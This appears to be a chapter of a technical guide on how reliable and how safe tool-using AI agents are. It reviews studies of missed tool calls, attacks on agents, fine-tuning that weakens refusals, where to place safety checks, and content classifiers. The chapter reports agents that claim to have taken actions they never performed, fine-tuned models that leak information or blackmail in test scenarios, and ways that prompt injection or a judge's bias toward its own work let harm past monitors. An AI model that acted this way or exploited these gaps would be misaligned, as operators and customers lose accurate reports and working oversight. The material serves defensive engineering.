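In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) examined why small models fail in a multi-agent system. They built one in LangGraph with three agents that check invoices against a company's records. An email agent reads the invoice, using text recognition if it is an image. A data agent looks up and updates a database, and a reconciliation agent coordinates the work and makes the final decision.

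Each model received 1,980 invented tasks, half of them with images. The researchers kept the prompts fixed and set the models to give the most predictable output. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.9% | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.6% | 8.6 |
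| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0% | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 8.7 |
| Functionary 8B | 7.5% | 5.6 |
| Functionary 70B | 53.2% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.7% | 18.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.5% | 9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 9.9 |

In 1,637 of its 1,704 failed tasks, the smallest Qwen model reached the final step, the database update, but never made a valid call to the update tool.

To find out why the models failed, the researchers read 200 failures from the two smallest Qwen models and the smaller Functionary model. In about 68 percent of them, the model answered in ordinary language without trying to call the tool. For Qwen2.5 3B, the share was about 89 percent. In the remaining 32 percent of the sample, the model tried to call the tool but got the call wrong. For example, it asked for `database_query` when the tool was called `db_query_tool`, or supplied parameters that did not exist.

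An omitted tool call is harder to catch than a malformed one. If a model names a tool that does not exist, the framework can report an error and the model has a chance to correct itself, but a reply that skips a needed call triggers no error. In the kettle shop, a support agent with this weakness might tell a customer that her refund is on its way without calling the refund tool. A filter for violence or hate would pass this false claim. The shop's own code could catch it by comparing the reply with the list of tools that ran.

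A call can also be well formed but wrong. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing details instead of asking the user. If a customer forgot to give her order number, such an agent might make one up.

Wrong tool names seem to be a better sign of a weak agent than errors in general. In Li and colleagues' tests, the leading models rarely used a wrong tool name, but every model sometimes made calls that failed when the tool ran. The number of these failed calls had no clear relation to overall success, and some models may have learned how a tool worked from the error messages.

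Larger models were not always more reliable in Huang and colleagues' tests. Functionary 70B completed fewer tasks than a Qwen model a tenth of its size, and Qwen2.5 72B did slightly worse than the 32B version. They also compressed the open models to fit on affordable hardware and did not test them uncompressed, so compression may explain part of the small models' poor performance. Still, the three GPT-4.1 models also improved with size, and the jump from 57 to 97 percent between two Qwen models is too large to dismiss.

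### Loops and poor recovery

Qwen2.5 7B often repeated the same decisions. Occasionally it exceeded LangGraph's limit of 25 steps, and the framework stopped it. As a result, the smaller model was not always faster. On an Apple laptop, the 7B model averaged 86 seconds per task and the 14B model averaged 60.

In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found similar loops in scientific work. They gave agents 259 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, and a library of 1,780 tools. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 tool calls per problem and solved 23.4 percent, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and solved 41.3 percent. Across all the models, however, the number of calls correlated only weakly with success (-0.18), so a high number of calls does not by itself identify a bad agent.

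The gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B grew with the length of the problem. On problems of up to three steps, GPT-5 solved 58.8 percent and Qwen3-VL-8B 44.4 percent. On problems of eight steps or more, they solved 34.6 and 7.0 percent. A developer who tested both models only on short problems would underestimate the difference. The larger Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct fell even further, from 57.1 to 4.6 percent, so a large model can have this weakness too.

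The researchers also measured how often a model made a correct move immediately after a mistake. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this recovery rate fell from 29 percent early in a task to 10 percent later and stayed low. Claude Sonnet 4's rate began at 40 percent, rose to 57, dropped to 9 and then climbed to 63. These swings may partly reflect small numbers of errors at some stages, but unlike the Qwen model, Claude often recovered late in a task.

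Poor recovery removes the main protection against compounding errors. In the retry calculation, a second attempt had the same chance of success as the first, but a model that repeats the failed call unchanged will almost certainly fail again unless the fault goes away by itself.

Some weak agents stop too soon. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.3 rounds of tool calls in the Tool Decathlon, compared with about 20 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and completed 3.7 percent of the tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that much of their tasks' difficulty comes from models finishing before they have looked at enough information. Limiting the number of steps would stop a loop but would not solve this problem.

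### Faults that produce no error message

An agent can recover only from a fault it notices. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* by interfering with the tools in 24 multi-step tasks, including booking travel and managing files. Each affected run had one fault. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an error message: a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a parameter because its name had apparently changed. In the fourth kind, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value, such as a number 20 to 60 percent too high or too low.

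Agents reported a problem in 91.3 percent of runs where the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8 percent of runs where it returned a wrong value without one. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of runs where the tool had worked properly, so some of the 58.8 percent may not have been real detections. A language model classified whether each agent had noticed the fault, and its classifications matched a human's in 86 percent of the cases both checked.

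In the kettle case, the search tool likewise reported no error, so the manager had no obvious reason to stop.

This weakness is not limited to small models. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with ordinary versions from the same families, but did not compare weak models with strong ones. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but recovered no more often. Three pairs are too few to prove that reasoning makes agents less observant, but the result is a reason not to pay for a reasoning model on the assumption that it will be more careful.

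Kraishan also told two Claude models to check every tool result. Detection of silent faults went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent, so the reminder made no real difference. Ordinary code may do better. If a stock tool reports 4,000 kettles for a shop whose warehouse can hold only 300, a simple range check can reject the number before any model reads it. The check would not catch a report of 15 kettles when there are 12.

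Agents in Kraishan's experiment made the same call with the same inputs three or more times in a row in less than 2 percent of runs with a fault, but models in SciAgentGym often repeated a failed call unchanged. The set-ups probably explain much of the difference. Kraishan's faults occurred only once and the next attempt usually worked, while a bad parameter in SciAgentGym kept failing until the model corrected it.

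### Stronger models leave out calls too

Naik and colleagues tested six models on 580 tasks in areas such as customer service, email and finance. They concluded that stronger models mostly leave out necessary tool calls, while weaker ones choose the wrong tool or repeat calls. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' conclusion. Most of Naik's team work at Vectara, whose agent platform they tested alongside LangChain and LlamaIndex.

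The table averages their results over the three frameworks. The last three columns give shares of each model's failures, so they do not show how often a model failed overall.

| Model | Overall score | Missing call | Repeated call | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2 | 46.8% | 21.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 53.2% | 20.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.9 | 57.0% | 21.3% | 13.5% |
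| Qwen3-Max | 67.6 | 38.7% | 29.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.7 | 55.3% | 21.8% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.6 | 36.8% | 30.8% | 24.4% |

The results are less clear-cut than the researchers' summary suggests. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-lowest score, but its failures resembled those of GPT-5.2 Pro. Only DeepSeek chose the wrong tool unusually often. Missing calls were the most common failure for every model, weak or strong.

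Comparing shares of failures exaggerates the contrast. If the percentages apply to all failed tasks, Claude left out a necessary call in about 12 of every 100 tasks and DeepSeek in about 13. DeepSeek's share is lower only because it made many other mistakes.

"Weak" also refers to very different levels of ability in the two studies. DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest model in this group, completed nearly two thirds of the tasks, while Qwen2.5 3B completed 14 percent of a simpler set.

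An agent can also fail by leaving out a tool call. Huang and colleagues' small models often answered in words when they should have used a tool. In Naik and colleagues' main example, an agent that knows how to use its tools creates a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. Each task had one correct sequence of calls, so an agent that sensibly decided a check was unnecessary would still have failed.

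One way to reconcile the findings is that very small models fail to act, somewhat better ones act too much, and the best ones sometimes take shortcuts. GPT-OSS-120B does not fit this pattern, and no study has tested the whole range of models on the same tasks.

The framework made little difference. Each model's score varied by less than four points across LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara, while the best and worst models were nearly ten points apart. A developer with an unreliable agent will probably gain more from a better model than from switching frameworks.

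Naik and colleagues also tested whether checks could make up for a weaker model. Before each tool call, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether the inputs were valid, whether the agent had skipped a necessary call, and whether the proposed call was relevant. If it found a problem, the agent could retry up to twice before the software blocked the call and alerted a person. These checks raised DeepSeek's score by 7.7 points, more than any other model's. Safety instructions in the prompt raised DeepSeek's score by 5.5 points but barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

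When Claude Opus 4.5 was the agent, the checks rescued 30 of 151 failed tasks and spoiled only 2 of 429 successful ones. That is a good result, but the checks require three extra model calls before each round of tool use. A team that chose DeepSeek to save money would also have to pay for Claude to run the checks.

### Whether a weaker model is also less safe

Incompetence and missing safety training are different faults, but either can make an agent do badly in a safety test. Incompetence can also improve the agent's result, because an attack fails if the model tries to carry it out and makes a mistake.

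Suppose a weak model goes along with 80 percent of attacks but completes only a quarter of those, for an attack success rate of 20 percent. A stronger model goes along with 40 percent and completes nine out of ten of those, for a rate of 36 percent. The stronger model refuses three times as often, yet more attacks succeed against it. Similarly, Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls in Gupta and colleagues' tests because it seldom called a tool.

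In some studies, however, weaker models were less vulnerable to attack. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tested ten models against attacks that arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. The attacks worked less often on less capable models. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), the models that produced better travel plans, financial articles and code were more likely to take harmful actions under attack.

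A capable model may also be better at following instructions that it should ignore. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three Llama models without special defences, and prompt injection worked most often against the strongest one on every test. Three models from one family are not much evidence, and their training may have differed somewhat. But *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) offers some support. Larger models resisted obvious attacks better but more often followed attacks that resembled a user's ordinary instructions.

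Other researchers found no dependable relationship between a model's size or ability and its resistance to attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large public competition to attack agents. More capable models were somewhat harder to attack overall, but o3-mini and o4-mini, which have similar abilities, differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly more robust. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) found no clear security advantage for larger open models, though models that scored higher on general agent ability tended to be more secure, with several exceptions.

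*AgentCanary* (2026) comes closest to supporting the claim that weaker models are less safe. In its tests, size helped but did not make a model robust, and post-training mattered a great deal. Avoiding harm and recognising the attack also often did not go together. An agent that avoids harm because it garbled the attacker's request might obey a simpler version of the same attack.

Naik and colleagues write that more capable models are generally safer, but their score measures whether an agent completed a task correctly. Fewer than a third of the tasks included a deliberate difficulty, and many of those involved missing data or tool errors instead of attacks. The result shows that capable models make fewer harmful mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they refuse more harmful requests.

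The open models attempted every one of Ding and colleagues' desktop tasks, while the Claude models were more cautious. The two groups differ in safety training as well as ability, so this comparison doesn't establish that ability explains the difference either.

When the kettle shop's customers are honest, a weak model is the greater risk because it is more likely to refund the wrong order or email the wrong person, but a more capable model could do more damage in an attack. If the shop replaces a small model with a better one, it should repeat its attack tests, since some attacks may have failed only because the old model could not carry them out.

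### Training for agent work can weaken refusals

A developer can make a small model more competent by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the job. Fine-tuning can also damage the model's safety training, even when the developer doesn't intend it.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that training models to perform agent tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them, even though the models already had safety training. To counter this, the researchers add a short text to the start of the agent's response to steer it towards refusing harmful requests. A program writes many candidate texts and keeps those that improve refusals without making the agent worse at ordinary tasks.

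*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested one large model, Llama 3.3 70B, in scenarios where a model with a particular goal could leak information or blackmail someone. The original model leaked information in 4.6 percent of runs. After training on examples of tool use that included harmful behaviour, it leaked information in about 24 percent. Removing the harmful actions from the examples hardly lowered the rate, and even training on examples that were harmless from the start raised the original model's rate to 15.5 percent.

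Tests for other kinds of deception, such as secretly working against instructions, found none before or after the training. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the increase in leaks.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on a task, can cause a related problem. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, studied models trained this way to search the web. The models usually turned a harmful request into a harmless search, but this protection broke down if something made them start a search before they could refuse. This happened in models of different families and sizes, so choosing a larger model would not have avoided it.

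Training can also improve safety. In *Meta-SecAlign*, training against prompt injection reduced successful attacks on all three Llama models, including the strongest. Albayaydh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some open models without safety training obeyed injected instructions more than 80 percent of the time, while safety-trained versions obeyed them much less often.

A developer who fine-tunes a model for agent work should therefore retest its refusals afterwards, with the tools attached. The original model's safety record is not enough, even if every fine-tuning example was harmless.

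### When a small model is good enough

Huang and colleagues give the most specific advice on model choice. They recommend Qwen2.5 32B for the highest reliability and the 14B version for most small businesses. They say developers who use a model smaller than 14B need extra validation and automatic retries and have to accept more failures.

These recommendations come from one kind of invoice task, and the models are no longer new. The 14B model's 3.4 percent error rate means 34 failures in every 1,000 invoices. That may be acceptable if a clerk reviews them anyway, but not if the system pays them automatically. The 32B model made no errors in the test, but its true failure rate on similar invoices could still be up to about 0.15 percent.

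Parameter count is a poor basis for choosing a model. In SciAgentGym, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 23.4 percent of the problems, while the larger Pixtral 12B solved 7.2 percent. More reasoning doesn't guarantee better results either. GPT-5 completed 30.6 percent of the Tool Decathlon tasks at its normal reasoning setting and 29.0 percent at the high setting, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Training on the right examples can make a small model better than a much larger one at a narrow job. SciAgentGym reports that training Qwen3-VL-8B on about 11,000 examples of scientific tool use raised its success rate from 23.4 to 30.1 percent. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, which is nearly 30 times larger, scored 23.9 percent. Training the 8B model on web search, files and calendars instead lowered its science score to 18.5 percent. Leaving examples of agents correcting errors out of the scientific training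 data also reduced the benefit.

A small model is most likely to be good enough when a task is short, uses few tools and produces output that ordinary code can check. The kettle shop could use one to sort incoming messages into repairs, refunds and deliveries. This task takes a single step, code can reject any answer that is not on the list, and a wrong label usually wastes only the time it takes to forward the message.

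The research agent is a worse place to save money, although searching the web and writing a summary may look easy. It reads pages written by strangers, and the other agents rely on its summary without seeing the sources. The support agent also needs a dependable model because it can send emails, which can't be recalled.

Before choosing a model, the shop should give each candidate the same real requests several times and count how many requests it handles correctly every time. It should check the tool records as well as the replies, since an agent may report that it has issued a refund without having called the refund tool.

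## Three places to put a safety check, tested on one support system

A developer who does not want to rely on the model alone can add a safety check, but must decide where to put it. In *Safeguarding AI Agents*, Domkundwar, Mukunda NS and colleagues (2024) tried three positions in a customer support system they built with CrewAI: a filter around the whole system, a safety agent that edits the final answer, and a manager that consults a safety agent before every hand-over. All three made the answers to harmful prompts much safer. The differences between the three were so small that one or two answers could explain them, and the researchers did not test harmless requests.

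The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. In 2024 the researchers found no usable safety test for agents, so they wrote their own prompts, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. But developers still have to choose among the same three places to put a safety check.

### One request in three designs

The support system answers customers' questions and can search the web. Suppose a customer asks in one message how to return a faulty kettle and how to write a letter that will frighten a neighbour.

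**With the filter**, GPT-4o reads the message before any agent does. It looks for harmful content and for tricks such as hiding a harmful request inside a longer one. It finds the threat and rejects the whole message, so the customer does not learn how to return the kettle either. If GPT-4o had missed the threat, it could still have blocked the system's answer after reading it.

**With the safety agent**, the incoming message reaches the support agent unchecked. The support agent writes an answer, which may include both the return instructions and the letter. The safety agent then edits the answer to comply with its written guidelines on harmful content. If this works, the customer receives the return instructions without the letter.

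**With a check at every hand-over**, the request takes a longer route:

1. The manager receives the message and asks the safety agent about it.
2. The safety agent objects to the letter. The manager drops that part and sends the question about the kettle to the research agent.
3. The research agent finds the return rules. The manager has the safety agent check them before it passes them to the support agent.
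4. The support agent writes the answer, the safety agent checks it, and the manager sends it to the customer.

### What each check sees and costs

| | Filter | Safety agent | Check at every hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The customer's message and the final answer | The final answer | The message, the text at each hand-over and the final answer |
| What it can do | Block | Edit | Object before the next step |
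| Extra model calls in the kettle shop | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Likely failure | Rejects the harmless part of a request with the harmful part | Leaves some harmful text in the answer | The manager skips the check or cannot reach the safety agent |

The call counts are calculated, not measured, on the assumption that the kettle shop adds each design to its existing system, which took seven calls to handle the request. Checking every hand-over raises the total to 13, because the safety agent makes three calls to give its verdicts and the manager makes three more to request them.

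Domkundwar and colleagues found that the hierarchy took about two to three minutes longer to answer than the version with the safety agent. They still suggest the hierarchy for automated emergency response, where a delay of that length could be dangerous. The filter was the easiest to add because it required few changes to the agents. A trained content classifier could do the same job faster, because guardrails based on language models are typically five to ten times slower, according to Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*.

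The forum post in the kettle case would not have reached the checker under any of the three designs, because even the one that checks every hand-over runs its first check only after the research agent has written its summary.

Some actions also bypass a check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including a program that keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended. A check can evaluate only what passes through the point where the developer placed it. A filter that reads only the customer's message and the final answer therefore can't block a payment that an agent makes with a tool, although Domkundwar and colleagues suggest that their filter could block financial transactions that break a firm's rules.

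The safety agent has the same problem, because an agent with an email tool could send the threatening letter before the answer is edited. A later guardrail, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), also checks just before the reply, because checking every tool call would add substantial overhead. Waiting until then is reasonable for an agent that only answers questions, but not for one that can send email.

The hierarchy checks more of the work, but it depends on the manager. In CrewAI's hierarchical process, the manager assigns tasks according to the other agents' abilities. If the only safeguard is an instruction to consult the safety agent, the manager's model may not follow it. Delegation can also fail for technical reasons. A user on CrewAI's forum reports that, in one setup, the manager's delegation tool often recognises only the manager itself and rejects the call. Ordinary code that runs the safety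 check at each hand-over would avoid both problems.

### The scores

Domkundwar and colleagues used 21 harmful prompts, some for an image generator. The prompts covered hate and harassment, weapons and violence, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The researchers kept prompts that had already succeeded against several models, so the scores without a safeguard do not measure how often ordinary customers would receive dangerous answers.

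Each answer received a score of 3 (completely safe), 2 (moderately safe), 1 (unsafe), or 0 (unsafe and highly dangerous). The table gives the average scores for the text prompts.

| Design | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1.87 | 1.31 | 1.69 | 1.81 |
| Filter | 2.94 | 2.75 | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Safety agent | 2.81 | 2.63 | 2.69 | 2.75 |
| Check at every hand-over | 3.0 | 2.81 | 2.88 | 2.94 |

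These averages look more precise than they are. All 16 are multiples of one sixteenth, to two decimal places, if the researchers truncated 1.875 to 1.87 instead of rounding up. Only about one in six two-decimal numbers between 0 and 3 has this property, so coincidence is unlikely. The two image scores, 2.20 and 3.00, are multiples of one fifth. The 21 prompts therefore probably included 16 for text and five for images. The researchers do not report this split, so the calculations below depend on this inference.

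With 16 prompts, a perfect total is 48 points. GPT-4o scored 48 (an average of 3.0) with the check at every hand-over and 47 (an average of 2.94) with the filter. The one-point difference comes from a single answer that was moderately safe instead of completely safe.

Across all four models, the systems lost 85 of 192 possible points without a safeguard, 18 with the safety agent, 8 with the filter and 6 with the check at every hand-over. Each check clearly helped on these prompts. But the filter and the hand-over check differ by only two points in 64 answers, and they tie on two models.

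A more consistent result is that the safety agent came last with every model. It lost two more points than the filter with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three more with the other two models. However, every model received the same prompts, and a single prompt scoring 0 or 1 instead of 3 could cause a gap of that size. The researchers report that the safety agent had particular trouble with weapons. It sometimes missed unsafe content or left general information that could still help someone cause harm. One or two weapons prompts might therefore explain why it came last.

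A perfect score on 16 prompts is also weak evidence of perfect safety. A system that failed on 17 percent of such prompts would still pass all 16 about one time in 20.

The designs also differ in which model does the checking, not only in where the check sits. The filter always used GPT-4o, even when a weaker model ran the agents. The other two designs used no outside model, so their safety agents apparently ran on the model under test. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a small model checking every hand-over tied with GPT-4o checking the two ends. The GPT-4o column is the fairest comparison because the same model did all the checking, and there the three designs are within three points of each other.

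The image result does not help compare the positions either. The safety agent raised the score from 2.20 to 3.00, but it read each prompt before the image generator ran, whereas the safety agent in the text system edited an answer after another agent had written it. The improvement also totals only four points across about five prompts.

### What the scores leave out

Domkundwar and colleagues did not test their designs on harmless requests, so their results don't show how many honest customers each design would turn away. This matters most for the filter, which refused most prompts outright. The hierarchy sometimes offered an alternative or answered the safe part of a request, but the 0 to 3 scale measures only safety, so that help did not raise its score.

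Kumar and colleagues treat wrongful blocks and delays as separate drawbacks. Their test set includes harmless prompts that look harmful, such as medical or legal questions containing alarming words. A kitchen shop could prepare similar tests, such as a customer who is cooking lamb and asks, "Which knife is best for boning a leg?"

Domkundwar and colleagues do not say whether one of the researchers, several people or a language model assigned the scores. They also do not report whether a second person or model checked them, or whether the scorer knew which design had produced each answer.

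*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that people and model judges disagreed on 15 to 41 percent of agent results, depending on the judge and the language. In one case, a judge recognised that the agent had started the task but still classified the result as an outright refusal. Even at the lowest rate, a model judge and a person would disagree on two or three of 16 answers. The GPT-4o filter and hierarchy differ on only one, so such disagreement could easily change the ranking.

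### A newer test of position and editing

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) ran a larger comparison with newer models, although their company, Responsible AI Labs, developed the guardrail they tested. They gave four models 400 scenarios with tools for tasks such as payments, email and file management. One check examined the model's text before allowing its tools to run, and another examined the proposed tool call.

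Without a guardrail, the models made unsafe tool calls in 10.6 percent of runs. The text check reduced this to 8.1 percent and the tool check to 7.7 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Which check worked better depended on the model. The tool check did better for the two GPT models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unsafe calls in 2.4 percent of runs with the text check, compared with 6.8 percent with the tool check. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in writing, it usually does not call the tool either. A developer who changes models may therefore also have to move the check.

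The two checks wrongly flagged about 2 percent of cases. If that rate held in the kettle shop, a check on 1,000 harmless requests a day would wrongly flag about 20. That is probably acceptable if a person can quickly release the flagged requests, but less so if the shop ignores them.

Verma and colleagues also compared blocking with editing. They took 426 answers that had scored poorly on a broad measure of responsible AI, which covers matters such as reliability and inclusivity as well as safety. They then tried three remedies:

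- discard the answer and let the model try again, without telling it what was wrong
- have a separate safety model rewrite the answer
- tell the original model what was wrong and let it revise the answer.

Rewriting by the safety model brought 96.9 percent of the answers up to the required score, compared with 49.1 percent for blind retries and 60.3 percent for revision by the original model. But it also lowered the answers' average usefulness from 4.70 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, while average usefulness was 4.78 after revision by the original model. The company's own evaluation both guided the repairs and measured their success, so the 96.9 percent figure may be too high. GPT-5.2 scored usefulness separately.

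Domkundwar's safety agent also rewrites another agent's work, so it might remove the threat from the answer to the kettle customer but also damage the return instructions. It could be safer to send the answer back to the support agent with a specific objection and then check the new version. The second check is necessary because revision can make an answer worse, as it did for 21 of the 169 answers that the original models failed to bring up to standard.

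### When the checker has the same blind spots

A safety agent that runs on the same model as the support agent may miss the same harms the support agent missed, even if the safety agent's overall accuracy is high.

Suppose testers send 100 harmful prompts to a support agent, which refuses 80 and answers 20. A checker that detects a random 80 percent of harmful content would catch about 16 of the 20 harmful answers and miss about four. A second checker, running on the same model as the agent, also detects 80 of the 100 cases, but they are the same 80 that the agent already refuses, so it misses all 20 harmful answers.

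Real checkers fall between these extremes. A model can often recognise harm when judging is its only task. When GPT-4o acted as the safety agent, it raised GPT-4o's score from 1.87 to 2.81, so it must have detected much of the harm it had produced as the support agent. SafeKeep, which asks a model to judge a request before giving it the normal tool specifications, also raised refusals without a second model.

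A separate safety agent helps when the wording of the prompt caused the original mistake. Domkundwar and colleagues found that models complied more readily when a prompt told them to imagine a scene or stressed how much depended on their help. A safety agent that reads only the resulting answer may avoid this effect. But a model that does not know what a thermal fuse does will lack that knowledge both when it answers and when it checks the answer.

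How the developer presents the answer to the checker also matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate the same action either in a fresh conversation or as something the model had just done. Models tended to rate the action as safer when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that contained a security flaw planted by a prompt injection. More reasoning did not reliably help. The bias came mainly from the code's position in the conversation, and telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

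The researchers say developers can avoid this fairly easily by putting the action and its history into a new context. A separate safety agent probably has a new context already if the framework gives it the draft as new input. Asking the support agent "Was that safe?" at the end of its own conversation is riskier and harder to test, because a model may judge other models' mistakes well and still miss its own.

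Even in a fresh context, a model may still favour familiar text. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) used questions about long documents and found that capable models often favoured answers they seemed to recognise as their own, even when a better answer was available. The evidence on safety is less clear. *ADVERSA* (2026) compared models' judgments of their own and other models' safety responses, but its sample of 15 conversations was too small to show whether models favour their own.

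Using a different model for the safety agent is sensible, and *MAS-Guard* (2026), a later layered design, runs its checks on a model independent of the acting agent's. But different models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a figure Reid and colleagues cite. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched only a third of the time. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy and other factors, models from the same company agreed on errors more often than other pairs, but only by about 2 percentage points on that test and 7 on another.

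More recent results also suggest that choosing models from different companies is not a reliable way to get independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors were about as closely correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. Using a more capable model may not help either, since both Kim and colleagues and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and ratings of answers, so the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller for harmful content.

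To test for shared blind spots, the kettle shop should collect harmful answers its support agent has written and count how many each candidate checker catches. A general test set would include many cases that the agent already refuses, and catching those adds little protection.

Giving the checker different information can help more than changing its model. A safety agent that saw both web pages alongside the draft email could trace the fuse advice to the forum, even if it ran on the support agent's own model. Some mistakes can be caught without a model's judgment. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that model-based guardrails can make unsafe actions less likely but cannot guarantee to prevent them, while fixed rules can guarantee that some requirements are met. The shop's limit on which addresses it may email is such a rule, and it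 would stop the letter to the neighbour.

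## Content classifiers and the filters of model hosts

The filter that Domkundwar and colleagues tested used GPT-4o, a general model, to look for harm. A content classifier does the same job with a model trained specifically to label text, and some hosts run one automatically on every call. The better classifiers catch most openly harmful chat messages but can do much worse with agents. In a 2026 test on transcripts of agents using tools, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard each missed more than 80 percent of the unsafe cases.

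### Scores and thresholds

A classifier checks a text against a list of categories. It returns a label, such as "unsafe", or a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means harm is more likely. The developer chooses a threshold, and the software blocks any text whose score reaches it. If the classifier scores each category separately, the software can compare the highest score with the threshold.

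The evaluation software for *Opir* (2026), a family of safety classifiers, uses a default threshold of 0.5. No threshold suits every application. Suppose, for example, that the kettle shop receives 1,000 messages, 50 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48 | 2 | 95 | 34% |
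| 0.5 | 42 | 8 | 19 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 96% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches six more harmful messages but also blocks 76 more honest customers. A classifier's recall is the share of harmful messages it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. In this example, the lowest threshold has a recall of 96 percent and a precision of 34 percent.

Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are. A real kettle shop might receive only 10 in 10,000. With the same error rates, a threshold of 0.5 would catch about eight of them and block about 200 harmless messages, so about 24 out of 25 blocked messages would be harmless.

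### Llama Guard

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, turned Meta's Llama 2 7B, a general language model, into a classifier. Its six categories are violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Each call gives the model four things:

1. the categories, with a description of what each one allows and forbids
2. an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the agent's
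3. the conversation
4. the format of the answer, which is "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the numbers of any violated categories.

In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. The classifier also assigns a probability to "unsafe" as its first word, and the developer can use that probability as a score.

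For training and testing, the researchers took the opening messages from a set of conversations and had a Llama model write one reply to each. Meta's in-house testers then labelled the resulting 13,997 pairs. Some categories were rare. Only 89 messages concerned self-harm, and the researchers kept a quarter of the data for testing, so the self-harm score for user messages is based on about 22 examples.

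Inan and colleagues measured accuracy with a score that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. On user messages from their own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.764. Random guessing would have scored about 0.48, since 48 percent of the messages were harmful. But the test followed Meta's definitions of harm, which gave Llama Guard an advantage. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service was slightly ahead, by 0.856 to 0.847. Both did considerably worse on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations on which neither had trained, where Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service 0.588.

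A classifier built on a language model has some of a language model's weaknesses. Inan and colleagues warn that prompt injection might alter or bypass Llama Guard's judgment, so a malicious web page could target the classifier as well as the agent. Dong and colleagues point out that the classifier's reliability depends on how well the model understands the categories.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

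Llama Guard's category list is part of its input, so a developer can change it without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues taught the model to follow the list by sometimes removing the category an example violated and relabeling the example "safe". A developer who leaves self-harm off the list should therefore expect the classifier to label self-harm content "safe".

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. According to *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), it comes in 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions and classifies content under a policy the developer supplies.

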